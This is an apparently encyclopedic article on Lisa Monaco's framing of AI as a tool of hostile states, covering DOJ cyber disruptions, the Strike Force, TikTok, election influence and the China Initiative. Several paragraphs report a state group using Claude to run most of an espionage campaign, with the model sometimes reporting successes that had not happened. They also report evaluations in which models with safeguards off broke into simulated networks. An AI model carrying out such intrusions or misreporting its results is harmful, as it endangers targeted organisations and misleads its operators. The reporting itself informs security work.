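# Lisa Monaco on Artificial Intelligence as a Threat from Hostile States

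## Who Lisa Monaco is and how she came to see AI as a security threat

Lisa Monaco is an American lawyer who served as Deputy Attorney General, the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department, under President Joe Biden from 2021 to January 2025. In speeches and interviews during 2023 and 2024, she argued that hostile states, especially China, use artificial intelligence (AI) for surveillance, hacking and covert influence, and that they steal American technology to get it. She set priorities for federal prosecutors based on this view, and their case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding became the main test of it in court.

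### From prosecutor to Microsoft

After law school and a clerkship, Monaco worked as counsel to Attorney General Janet Reno from 1998 to 2001, according to a profile by Smith (2025), *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired*. She then became a federal prosecutor in Washington. In the years after the September 11 attacks, she was chief of staff to FBI director Robert Mueller while the Bureau was shifting from solving crimes to preventing attacks. She led the Justice Department's National Security Division from 2011 to 2013, the first woman to do so, and advised President Barack Obama on homeland security and counterterrorism from 2013 to 2017.

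That White House job included a briefing with the president every morning. At first terrorism took up much of the time. By the end of her tenure she was spending more of each briefing on hacking, particularly by foreign states, as Monaco (2023) recalled in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on the Justice Department's Role*, a speech at the University of Chicago. Her later approach to AI follows the same pattern of applying to a new threat what worked against the last one.

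Microsoft had named Monaco its president of global affairs by early June 2025, according to Roach (2025) in *Cross-party politics*, though Smith, going by Monaco's LinkedIn profile, puts her arrival in July. President Donald Trump revoked her security clearances in March 2025 and called on Microsoft to fire her on September 26, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Microsoft to Fire Former Biden Aide Lisa Monaco* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment. The Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco* still listed her as president of global affairs in mid-2026.

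### Why a department of prosecutors takes on foreign states

The Justice Department prosecutes federal cases. It also contains the FBI, which investigates crime and hunts foreign spies inside the United States. In Britain, the job of hunting spies belongs to MI5, a security service that has no power to arrest or charge anyone. Monaco argued that the Justice Department had a role against hostile states because it could both hunt spies and prosecute.

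She explained the practical advantage in a September 2024 interview with the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Evidence from an investigation may lead to an indictment, but it can also help other officials draw up sanctions or put a foreign company on a list of restricted buyers. An allied government may also be able to use it under its own laws. She said the department looks for the tool that would best disrupt the threat, regardless of which agency it belongs to.

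Before 2006, the department kept its counterterrorism and counterespionage prosecutors separate from its intelligence lawyers, who obtain secret surveillance orders from a special court. Congress and the executive branch spent the years after 2001 removing such barriers, and the National Security Division brought the two groups together, as Monaco described in *Assistant Attorney General Lisa Monaco Speaks at the ABA Standing Committee*. She admitted there that the two missions can conflict. Officials learn more the longer they watch a foreign agent, but arresting the agent to stop the damage ends the surveillance.

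### The all-tools approach, from terrorism to hacking

Monaco calls choosing among these options the "all-tools approach", a phrase she used long before she spoke about AI. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Lisa Monaco Speaks*, an October 2012 speech to a cybercrime conference in Seattle, Monaco (2012) said that the methods developed against terrorism should now be used against state hackers. The speech already contained much of her later case. She cited an official finding that Chinese actors were the world's most persistent perpetrators of economic espionage. She also warned that a company's outer defenses do little to stop trusted insiders, and gave the example of a chemist who e-mailed an employer's new process to a Chinese university where a job was waiting.

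Monaco had learned from September 11 that convicting terrorists after an attack is no success if the government could have prevented it. As Deputy Attorney General, she applied that lesson to hacking. In February 2022, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks at Annual Munich Cyber Security Conference*, she announced that prosecutors and agents would consider disruptive action at every stage of a hacking investigation, even where it might tip off the suspects and prevent an arrest. She conceded that this is not a trial lawyer's first instinct. Five months later, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Keynote Address at International Conference*, Monaco (2022) gave the practical reason that more and more hackers work from countries that will not hand them over.

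Her favorite example was Cyclops Blink. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had planted this malicious software on firewall devices, which guard the edge of an office network. The infected devices formed a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller. A small number of devices passed on the GRU's commands, and thousands of others, the bots, carried them out.

The Justice Department (2022) has given a fairly detailed account of what happened next:

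1. On February 23, 2022 American and British agencies published a warning about the malware. The same day WatchGuard, which made many of the devices, released tools to find and remove it.
2. Owners cleaned thousands of devices, but by mid-March most of the machines originally infected still carried the malware.
3. On March 18 a court gave the department permission to act on the command devices itself.
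4. The FBI communicated directly with the malware on those devices, copied it and deleted it. It also closed the ports through which the GRU had been getting in.

The department acted under an ordinary search warrant, but its technique was more unusual. Monaco said that the department's own staff had worked out how to impersonate the GRU's messages to its botnet. Once the command devices were clean, the GRU could no longer control the bots beneath them, and the FBI never had to touch those bots.

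Monaco said the operation disabled the network before Russia could use it against Ukraine, the United States or their allies. Russia's loss of control over the network is well documented. It is harder to know whether an attack was coming, and the department did not publish evidence of a particular plan. SC Media's *DoJ disrupts Cyclops Blink Botnet, removes malware from victim devices* (2022) pointed out that the court order let officials access private equipment without the owners' consent, although the department said they collected only the malware and the devices' serial numbers. An owner could undo the port closure by restarting the device, and the bots remained open to reinfection until someone patched them.

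The GRU did not give up, and in January 2024 the Justice Department (2024) used another court-authorized operation against a different GRU botnet, made up of hundreds of small routers. Just Security's *Friction, Framing & U.S. Cybersecurity-Related Actions Against Russia* treats such takedowns as a way to make life harder for Russian hackers, which seems the right way to judge them.

The method applies only partly to AI. Officials can locate a botnet's command devices and wipe them, but they cannot wipe a chip design or software from every computer in another country once somebody has copied it there. To counter technology theft, officials must therefore rely almost entirely on preventing the transfer.

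### From one sentence to the top of the list

Monaco described the threat in a speech at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, in February 2023. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Disruptive Technologies* divides it into three parts. The first is cyberattacks by states, often working with criminal gangs. The second is what she called the weaponization of data, meaning the gathering of personal information on a huge scale for surveillance and espionage. The third is the use and abuse of "disruptive technology", her term for innovations that fuel new military and national security capabilities.

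The parts overlap, since hacking is both a danger in itself and a way to obtain data and technology. The third part stands out for the range of defenses she attached to it. These included screening foreign investment in American companies, watching American investment that might help build up a rival's military, and new limits on the sale of advanced chips. She also launched a new enforcement body that day, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force.

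Only one sentence in all of this mentions AI. In the part about data, Monaco said that AI and algorithms would make large datasets more useful to those who hold them. Her example of a critical technology was semiconductors. Her speech the following month, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Defending the Rule of Law* (Monaco, 2023), was entirely about hostile states. It covered assassination plots, spyware, corruption and propaganda, but did not mention AI.

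In her Chicago speech in early November 2023, Monaco said that no new technology posed a more urgent challenge than AI. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told the Justice Department to prepare for AI's effects on national security. In February 2024, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks at the University of Oxford*, she called AI "the ultimate disruptive technology" and said the Strike Force would put it at the top of its enforcement list.

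The Oxford speech covers many more subjects than the one at Chatham House, and hostile states are one of several. Monaco began with the Justice Department, which was already using AI to trace the source of illegal drugs and to sort the more than a million tips the public sends the FBI each year. She said that every new technology is a double-edged sword and that AI may be "the sharpest blade yet". The dangers she listed included biased decisions, child sexual abuse material, novice hackers and repressive governments, and she spent the most time on the elections due that year. She also promised rules for the government's use of AI and announced Justice AI, six months of consultations with outside experts. The department's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Trip to London* was more explicit about security, naming "the theft and misuse of disruptive technologies, especially artificial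 intelligence" as an emerging challenge that Britain and America shared.

Monaco pointed to the executive order, the coming elections and a few early cases of AI misuse in campaigns, but not to any new AI capability that a hostile state had acquired in the intervening twelve months. Her argument was still largely that autocracies acquire technology and turn it against their own people and their rivals, but AI had moved from the margin of that argument to its center. In early 2024 the ranking was more a forecast than a finding, which does not make it wrong, since an official may well see a danger before there are many cases of it. She kept to the ranking after leaving government and joining Microsoft. In the 2025 GZERO Media interview *How AI is transforming cybersecurity*, she spoke of adversaries working at a speed and scale "often fueled by AI".

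### Old law for a new technology

Monaco did not think the danger called for a new body of law. At Oxford she borrowed an argument that Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and University of Chicago professor, had made about the internet in 1996. Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, horse racing and people kicked by horses. Easterbrook argued that nobody would gain from gathering these into a single "Law of the Horse", because the rules that matter belong to the general law of sales or of injuries. Monaco applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that price fixing with AI is still price fixing and identity theft with AI is still identity theft.

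She qualified this with an analogy to guns. American courts punish a crime more severely if the offender used a firearm, because the weapon makes the crime more dangerous. AI can also make a crime more dangerous, so prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where its misuse had made an offense significantly worse. If the sentencing rules proved too weak, the department would ask for changes to them.

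*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes Easterbrook's side in this continuing debate, arguing that from the printing press to generative AI, people "have called reflexively for new statutes, new rules, and new agencies". It also cites scholars who disagree, including Ganesh Sitaraman, who holds that regulation must change to match the global structure of online platforms. Monaco's own record suggests that her principle works better for crimes, such as fraud, that remain the same whatever tool is used, than for the contest between states. Congress wrote a new statute to address concerns about TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, and Monaco defended it to the Atlantic Council as a response to the moment.

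The principle also depends on there being a culprit. Monaco's answer to AI is to find the person or government responsible and stop them, which does not help when neither intended the harm. She talked about the misuse of AI by people and states, not about loss of control, the possibility that an AI system might pursue harmful ends that nobody gave it. The risk she described to the Atlantic Council was "deliberate misuse", and at Oxford she came nearest to the other kind when she promised to test the government's own systems for accuracy, fairness and safety. Yuval Levin, the scholar from whom she took the Easterbrook story, has faced the objection that such a modest approach cannot suit a technology that might kill everyone. In National Review, he called it an odd question and attributed much of the fear to "delirious catastrophism". Monaco did not address the question.

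For the theft of AI technology, Monaco relied on existing law, namely two trade-secret crimes and a set of trade rules. The U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2011) defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

- **Trade secret theft** (18 U.S.C. § 1832) is taking such a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that the owner will suffer. It carries up to 10 years in prison, and no foreign government need be involved.
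- **Economic espionage** (18 U.S.C. § 1831) is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a body that such a government substantially controls or sponsors, or one of its agents. The maximum is 15 years and a $5 million fine, under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021).

Export controls, by contrast, forbid the sale of sensitive goods, software and know-how abroad, or require a license for it. A company can break them with products that it made and owns, because the offense depends on where the goods go.

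The two theft crimes differ in what the thief intended or knew. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, lists this as the first thing prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. They must show that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, but they need not show that that government ordered the theft or gained anything from it.

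## What hostile states do with AI: surveillance, hacking and influence

Monaco wanted prosecutors to use these laws because she expected hostile governments, once they had AI, to use it to watch people, break into computer networks and sway foreign voters. In 2023 and 2024 she could cite real cases of AI in influence campaigns, but almost none in surveillance of Americans or in hacking. Since then, evidence of AI in hacking has grown fastest.

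### Why old data might become more dangerous

At Chatham House, Monaco said personal data fuels the "surveillance and intelligence states" of America's adversaries. She cited American intelligence agencies' finding that China leads the world in using surveillance and censorship to track its population and repress dissent. She said China also gathers data abroad, by hacking and through companies, and that data obtained today "could be used in new and frightening ways tomorrow".

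A government that steals millions of medical, travel and financial records has more than its analysts can read. Software can match names across the files and pick out officials who are in debt or travelers who may be spies. This makes the records more useful without further theft. Fingerprints and genetic data stay useful longer than addresses and passwords, which people change. Monaco gave no example of a foreign state applying AI to data it had stolen years before. Outsiders would struggle to find one because the work happens on the thief's own computers.

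If she was right, the government needed to act before the data left the country. Hackers could steal it, but American data brokers could also legally sell much of it to foreign buyers. In February 2024 President Biden signed an executive order against bulk sales of sensitive data to "countries of concern", and the Justice Department wrote the rule, which took effect in April 2025. The rule covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It bars brokers from selling large sets of Americans' sensitive data to those countries or to companies and people tied to them, and sets security conditions for some other dealings, such as hiring and supply contracts.

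The rule applies to human genome data on more than 100 people, and to health or financial records on more than 10,000. This fits Monaco's reasoning, since the limit is strictest for the data that goes out of date most slowly. But the rule cannot recover data already sold or stolen, and it does little to stop hackers.

### Whether Chinese companies must share what they have

Monaco said at Chatham House that under China's doctrine of "civil-military fusion", any advance a Chinese company makes "must be shared with the state" if it has a military application. She also said that China's national security law requires any company doing business there to make its data accessible to the government. She concluded that Beijing is probably reading whatever personal data such companies gather.

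Most specialists call the policy military-civil fusion. It aims to draw civilian technology, talent and money into military use, but people disagree about how much compulsion it involves. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the claim that companies are legally obliged to take part as one of four common myths. Kania and Laskai found that the policy relied more on incentives than on coercion. China had set up more than 35 investment funds for it since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion, although some of the funds apparently never spent all they raised.

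Even with that money on offer, only a small proportion of private companies had worked on defense projects. Many found commercial customers more profitable, and those that wanted military work ran into licensing and secrecy requirements. The army still bought mostly from large, inefficient state-owned companies. Kania and Laskai therefore saw Chinese leaders' attention to fusion as a sign of weakness. This is a strong objection to Monaco's version, because Beijing would have had much less need for the policy if companies had already been handing over every useful advance.

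The same brief concedes that the Chinese authorities can force a company to hand over its technology even without a legal basis. In Defense One (2021), Kania and Laskai added that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. Two months after Monaco's speech, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), Kania told a congressional commission that military-civil fusion was an important part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States, and might matter especially in fields such as AI. Monaco overstated the duty, but a company that Beijing pressured would have little protection.

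Newer evidence shows private companies playing a larger part. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. However, eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most awards were still state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector.

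The notices come only from public sources, so they leave out classified work, and many of the "private" companies probably have state ties that they do not report. The 2,090 notices that gave a value also total only $535.5 million, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy had brought in the new suppliers. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, is more confident that the policy has sped up the modernization of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

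Altogether 3,789 organizations bid for these contracts. Since the Chinese army advertises and pays for AI, companies evidently don't have to hand over every advance. This matters for American policy because, if companies can choose whether to supply the military, someone has to find out which ones do. If they all had to share everything, a sale to any of them would be a sale to the army. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data were not under American sanctions. Kania and Laskai had warned of the opposite mistake, suspecting everyone Chinese, which disrupts useful research and still misses the people actually passing on technology.

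### The case against TikTok's owner

Monaco applied these concerns to TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it shut out of the American market. Monaco told the Atlantic Council in September that the law was aimed at foreign ownership and did not censor American speech. She said its central purpose was to "break the ties that bind TikTok to Beijing". A hostile state with influence over an app on millions of phones could secretly manipulate what its users saw.

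Monaco's evidence was declassified intelligence, filed in court, that TikTok and ByteDance had acted on Chinese government demands to censor content outside China. The first Trump administration had offered weaker evidence when it tried to ban the app, partly on the ground that TikTok was an active participant in military-civil fusion. Kania and Laskai wrote in Defense One that the administration "could produce scant evidence of national security harm". The newer intelligence does not by itself show that Beijing had altered what Americans watched or taken their data.

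Monaco's argument did not strictly need that proof, because a law about ownership deals with what an owner could do. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk from the app's data collection. That reasoning is closer to Monaco's remarks at Chatham House than to the fear of manipulated content that she stressed in September.

### Hacking: novices and professionals

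At Oxford, Monaco said that AI was creating opportunities for "wanna-be hackers" and "supercharging" the threat from the most sophisticated cybercriminals. AI can supply some of the skill that novices lack, and it can save experts time by taking over routine work, so that the same team attacks more targets. China and Russia already have plenty of expert hackers, so they should mainly gain speed and scale. A government with few hackers of its own is in a position more like the novice's.

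She cited no state hacking operation that had used AI, and she never described Cyclops Blink as one. Legal Newsline's *Deputy AG Lisa Monaco highlights AI's role at RSA Cybersecurity Conference 2024* (2024) reports that she spoke at the conference about state-controlled botnets that the department had dismantled with help from private companies, but it mentions no state attack that used AI. Her claim was a reasonable inference in early 2024 from what the tools could do.

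In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude's output sometimes described successes that had not happened, so the attackers had to check it. The case supports what Monaco said about skilled attackers, but it is weaker evidence about novices because the people running the campaign were skilled.

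The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results on December 1, 2026 for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which any government and most criminals could easily afford.

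The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. A setup error also gave the models some extra access at the start. An ordinary customer would face the safeguards, and a well-run company would have people watching for intruders. A state that had built or stolen a model this strong could remove the safeguards, which is one reason the theft of AI technology mattered so much to Monaco.

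American cyber officials have sounded less alarmed. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that AI's ability to find flaws and write code "hasn't created a new set of problems", according to CyberScoop. He thought it had exposed weaknesses that organizations had neglected for decades. Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI official, likewise recommended basic cyber hygiene, meaning routine work such as installing updates. Monaco also saw AI as making existing crimes worse, so the disagreement is mostly about remedies. She put more weight on finding and disrupting attackers, while Cairncross put more on fixing the weaknesses in their targets. His remedy is harder to rely on alone when attackers can exploit flaws faster, because there is less time to repair them.

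### What Monaco has said since joining Microsoft

Since 2025, Monaco has spoken publicly mostly about hacking and trust in technology. At the Paris Peace Forum in autumn 2025, she said that half of cyber incidents now involved ransomware or extortion. In remarks that GZERO Media (2025) published on November 2, she said that attacks companies had once treated as a business risk had become "a societal challenge" because they hit hospitals and other critical systems. In a joint interview with Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, she said that "AI is both a tool and a weapon" (GZERO Media, *Jacinda Ardern and Lisa Monaco on cybersecurity, AI, and protecting democracy*).

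At the Justice Department, Monaco had talked about indictments, sanctions and seizures as remedies, but in her new job she asked governments, companies and civil society to "pool our resources, pool our expertise". On March 25, 2026, as geopolitical tension was raising doubts about digital infrastructure, she told GZERO Media (2026) that "people won't use technology that they don't trust". On July 15 she joined the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service on an Aspen Security Forum panel on digital resilience. GZERO Media's *How can AI help defend against cyberattacks?* (2026), published on September 25, is an interview with her about how AI is changing cybersecurity and what governments should do about it. The GZERO interviews were a friendly setting, because Microsoft is GZERO's partner in the series.

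Microsoft has made more specific claims than Monaco has. Microsoft (2025) wrote that nation states "continue to accelerate AI use" in hacking and influence operations. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) said that the cost of sophisticated capabilities was falling and that AI agents were beginning to automate more stages of an attack. Frederick Humphries, another Microsoft executive, told the UN Security Council on November 24, 2026 that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack was under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026).

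Few organizations can see as much as Microsoft, which screens 5.2 billion emails a day for its customers. But it also sells security products, so it gains when customers are worried. Its claim about faster attacks agrees in direction with the British test results, which come from a body that has no products to sell.

### Influence and the 2024 elections

Foreign malign influence is the department's term for covert or deceptive efforts by a foreign state to sway another country's public opinion or elections. More than half the world's population could vote in 2024, and Monaco told her Oxford audience that foreign governments could use AI to write incendiary posts that radicalize people, to impersonate sources that voters trust, and to spread falsehoods about the voting itself through chatbots, fake images and cloned voices. Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton advised clients about the warning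 in *DOJ Announces Initiative to Combat AI-Assisted Crime* (Cantwell, Ceresney and colleagues, 2024), which identified election security as one of two areas on which the department would focus its AI enforcement.

Monaco said that misuse of AI had already played out in elections "from Chicago and New Hampshire to Slovakia". These were weak examples of a threat from hostile states. In New Hampshire, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the primary, but an American political consultant turned out to be behind it.

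In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm that ran 968 fake accounts on X. An editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organized the development of the bot farm's software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had helped run the project. The software used AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American, whose accounts posted in support of Russian government aims.

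By the time of her Atlantic Council interview in September, Monaco could describe three governments with different aims:

- **Russia** was the dominant actor and was trying to influence the presidential election.
- **Iran** was increasing its efforts, also in the presidential race. It used webs of fake personas and AI-generated content, and it exploited the war in Gaza "almost like kerosene" to stir up protest.
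- **China** was leaving the presidential campaign alone and trying to influence races further down the ballot.

She said that AI was fueling and accelerating all of it, but she described its use in only one of her two main Russian cases. In that case, the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that she said was acting at President Vladimir Putin's direction, targeted particular groups of voters with AI-generated content. In the other, RT sent millions of dollars through shell companies to a business in Tennessee, which used American commentators with real audiences to spread Russian messages. The commentators did not know who was paying.

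Monaco did not expect these campaigns to decide the election. She told the Atlantic Council that she had "a great deal of confidence" in the vote because state and local officials run it separately and the government was telling the public what it found. Later assessments support her confidence more than her alarm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no good evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the American result.

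The Turing researchers added that this was largely because nobody had enough data on how such material affects voters. Meta's figure has a similar limit, since it counts content that fact-checkers reviewed and labeled, and they may miss a good fake. The flood Monaco feared at Oxford does not appear to have arrived in 2024, but it is still unknown whether smaller campaigns changed some people's minds.

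Governments are still interested in deepfakes. Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests and found that it was exploring deepfake tools, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The requests show what the military would like to have, but not whether it has used such tools on foreign voters.

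OpenAI's account of two campaigns, published on October 8, 2026, shows more precisely what AI now contributes. The company had banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a front research center in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of the claims based on them spread widely enough for officials to deny them. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The Iranians also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention. As with RT's business in Tennessee, the material spread most widely when real people or publications distributed it.

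## How AI technology reaches hostile states and what Monaco did to stop it

A government needs capable models to use AI in any of these ways, and it needs advanced chips and people who know how to use them to build its own. Monaco expected hostile states, above all China, to take much of this from American companies. At Chatham House she listed cyber theft, sanctions evasion and foreign investment as ways they would do it. Her prosecutors also pursued employees who left with their employers' files.

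### The routes and the laws that cover them

Prosecutors can charge a thief who works from abroad, but they often cannot arrest him. *Three Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, Texas Border Business' reprint of a September 2024 Justice Department release, describes one such case. Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned defense company, allegedly posed as American researchers in emails and asked their colleagues for aerospace software. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and identity theft, but he was still at large.

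An employee who copies secret files is usually in the United States at the time, so agents have a chance to arrest him. Prosecutors usually charge him with trade secret theft, which doesn't require them to prove he had ties to a foreign government.

The Commerce Department decides which exports need a license based on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use, according to the New York Law Journal's *In the 'Strike Zone'*. Many controlled items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Commerce has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

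**Investment in American companies.** A foreign buyer can get technology by buying the company that owns it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews such deals. It can set conditions, and the president can block a sale. Monaco said that CFIUS dated from an era of "brick-and-mortar transactions", while the greatest risks now came from deals for datasets, software and algorithms. President Biden had also told the committee to consider whether several investments in one industry, each harmless alone, added up to a threat.

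**American investment abroad.** In February 2023 the government was exploring how to monitor American investment abroad. Biden ordered limits that August, and the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025, less than three weeks before Monaco left office. The rule bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that train very large models. It also requires Americans to report some other AI investments. Chinese companies can still raise money elsewhere, but they lose the contacts and advice that American investors bring.

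Both kinds of investment control work before any technology is transferred, which fits Monaco's preference for prevention. Criminal law is usually applied later, and the Disruptive Technology Strike Force was her attempt to use it earlier.

### How the Strike Force worked

The Justice Department's National Security Division and Commerce's export control bureau jointly led the Strike Force. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, which handles smuggling, supplied agents. Prosecutors came from 14 federal offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. By its first anniversary, the Strike Force had 15 local teams, and the Defense Department's criminal investigators had joined.

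A case could develop roughly as follows:

1. Analysts searched intelligence and trade data for suspicious buyers, or a company reported something. Monaco told the Atlantic Council that some of the best cases relied on tips and cooperation from the private sector.
2. Agents and prosecutors in one of the local teams investigated, with help from export control specialists in Washington.
3. If they had the evidence, prosecutors brought charges.
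4. Whether or not anyone could be brought to court, Commerce could issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a business off from controlled American goods.

Besides prosecuting cases, the Strike Force issued denial orders against 29 businesses in its first year, including airlines and freight forwarders. Such an order can hurt a company even if its owners are never tried in an American court.

The Strike Force's list of technologies included AI from the beginning, alongside supercomputing, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and biosciences. The law firm Steptoe noted that the scope of "disruptive technologies" had no clear definition, so officials had wide discretion in choosing cases. Monaco's decision in February 2024 to put AI first guided that discretion without creating a new crime or giving officials new powers. The change seems to have come quickly. About a week before she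 announced it at Oxford, Monaco congratulated the Strike Force on its first year in *Deputy Attorney General Monaco Delivers Virtual Remarks* without mentioning AI.

### Mostly Russia, and mostly ordinary parts

The Strike Force announced its first five cases in May 2023. Two dealt with networks buying technology for Russia, and a third with a Chinese supplier of graphite for Iranian missiles. In the other two, prosecutors accused software engineers of stealing code to benefit Chinese competitors.

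One of the engineers, Weibao Wang, had worked on self-driving cars at Apple. *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* (2023) accuses him of taking thousands of documents containing source code for the project. He had left Apple for the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars. After agents searched his home, he left for China. Apple had already lost self-driving secrets to another engineer, Xiaolang Zhang. Agents arrested Zhang in 2018, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

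The Department of Justice's *FACT SHEET* (2024) describes all 14 cases from the first year. Seven involved Russia, four China and three Iran. Only Wang's case clearly concerned AI. The others concerned technology such as microelectronics, aircraft parts, navigation sensors and missile-detection technology. Some of the chips could be used in drones and guided missiles, but they were not the specialized processors that companies use to train AI.

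By mid-September 2024 the count had risen to 34 defendants in 24 cases. Monaco told the Atlantic Council later that month that the Strike Force had arrested more than twenty people. The newest cases involved drone electronics, laser welding machines for a Russian nuclear weapons plant and the aerospace software that Song wanted. None concerned AI. The best-known AI case was Linwei Ding's, which prosecutors had announced in March.

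The September cases are a poor test of Monaco's new priority because there had been only seven months to redirect export investigations. The early record is easier to interpret. Russia needed a steady supply of parts for its war, and the Strike Force went after the people supplying them. This work was useful but provides little evidence about how AI technology was reaching China. The number of arrests also doesn't show how much the investigators missed.

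### What became of the Strike Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi reorganized the department's national security work on February 5, 2025, her first day in office. She disbanded KleptoCapture, the task force that had pursued Russian oligarchs' assets and worked on the Strike Force's Russian cases. White & Case's *DOJ implements major changes to national security priorities* lists the other units she closed, including the Foreign Influence Task Force and a unit that investigated companies for national security crimes, but it does not list the Strike Force.

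On April 1, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) credited the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with coordinating a case about parts for Iranian drones. That September, the New York Law Journal reported that the strike force "remains in operation", but quoted an observer at a Commerce conference who said that in enforcement, China was "hot, Russia not so much".

After that, the Strike Force's name is harder to find. The department's main announcements of AI chip cases in late 2025 and March 2026 credit many of the same agencies but don't mention it. The Strike Force may have continued quietly, or its members may have kept working together without it. Either way, enforcement continued. Commerce's export bureau asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 budget year, up from $235 million, and for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Mondaq. Prosecutors also kept some Russian cases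 going. In July 2026 a court sentenced a freight manager arrested under Biden to 18 months for helping ship oil and gas equipment to Russia.

### The China Initiative and the fear it left behind

The main objection to this kind of enforcement is that it treats scientists as suspects because they are Chinese. The objection comes from the China Initiative, which the first Trump administration's Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly used the initiative against academics who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or funding to their universities or to American grant agencies.

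Several of these cases failed. In September 2021, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. A 2021 *MIT Technology Review* analysis of the Initiative's cases found that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted.

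The harm went beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin working in the United States, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower. But even a smaller exodus would work against Monaco's purpose, because researchers who move to Beijing can take years of experience with them without stealing any files.

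Matthew Olsen, who headed the National Security Division under Monaco, ended the Initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no decision based on bias, but he accepted that the name, and the grouping of cases under it, had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Its replacement covered hostile states generally, and his division would supervise cases about academic disclosure more closely. The department's answer was to keep pursuing espionage by the Chinese government but judge people by what they had done.

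The Strike Force, which Olsen helped lead a year later, fits that reply fairly well. Half of its 14 first-year cases were about Russia, and one of its four China cases was against a Belgian. None was based on a professor's failure to disclose a grant. An export case also requires evidence about a particular item and its destination, which is harder to confuse with ordinary academic contact.

The theft cases are closer to the problem with the China Initiative. Its investigators had often treated links to Chinese "talent programs", which recruit experts from abroad, as a warning sign, though many scientists had joined them openly. The engineer Chenguang Gong, a defendant from the Strike Force's first year, had sought money from such programs, but the evidence against him went much further. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and he later pleaded guilty to trade secret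 theft. The Strike Force's published cases do not show the pattern that discredited the Initiative. However, they cannot show how many innocent people agents questioned, and much of the fear comes from such questioning.

### Smuggled chips

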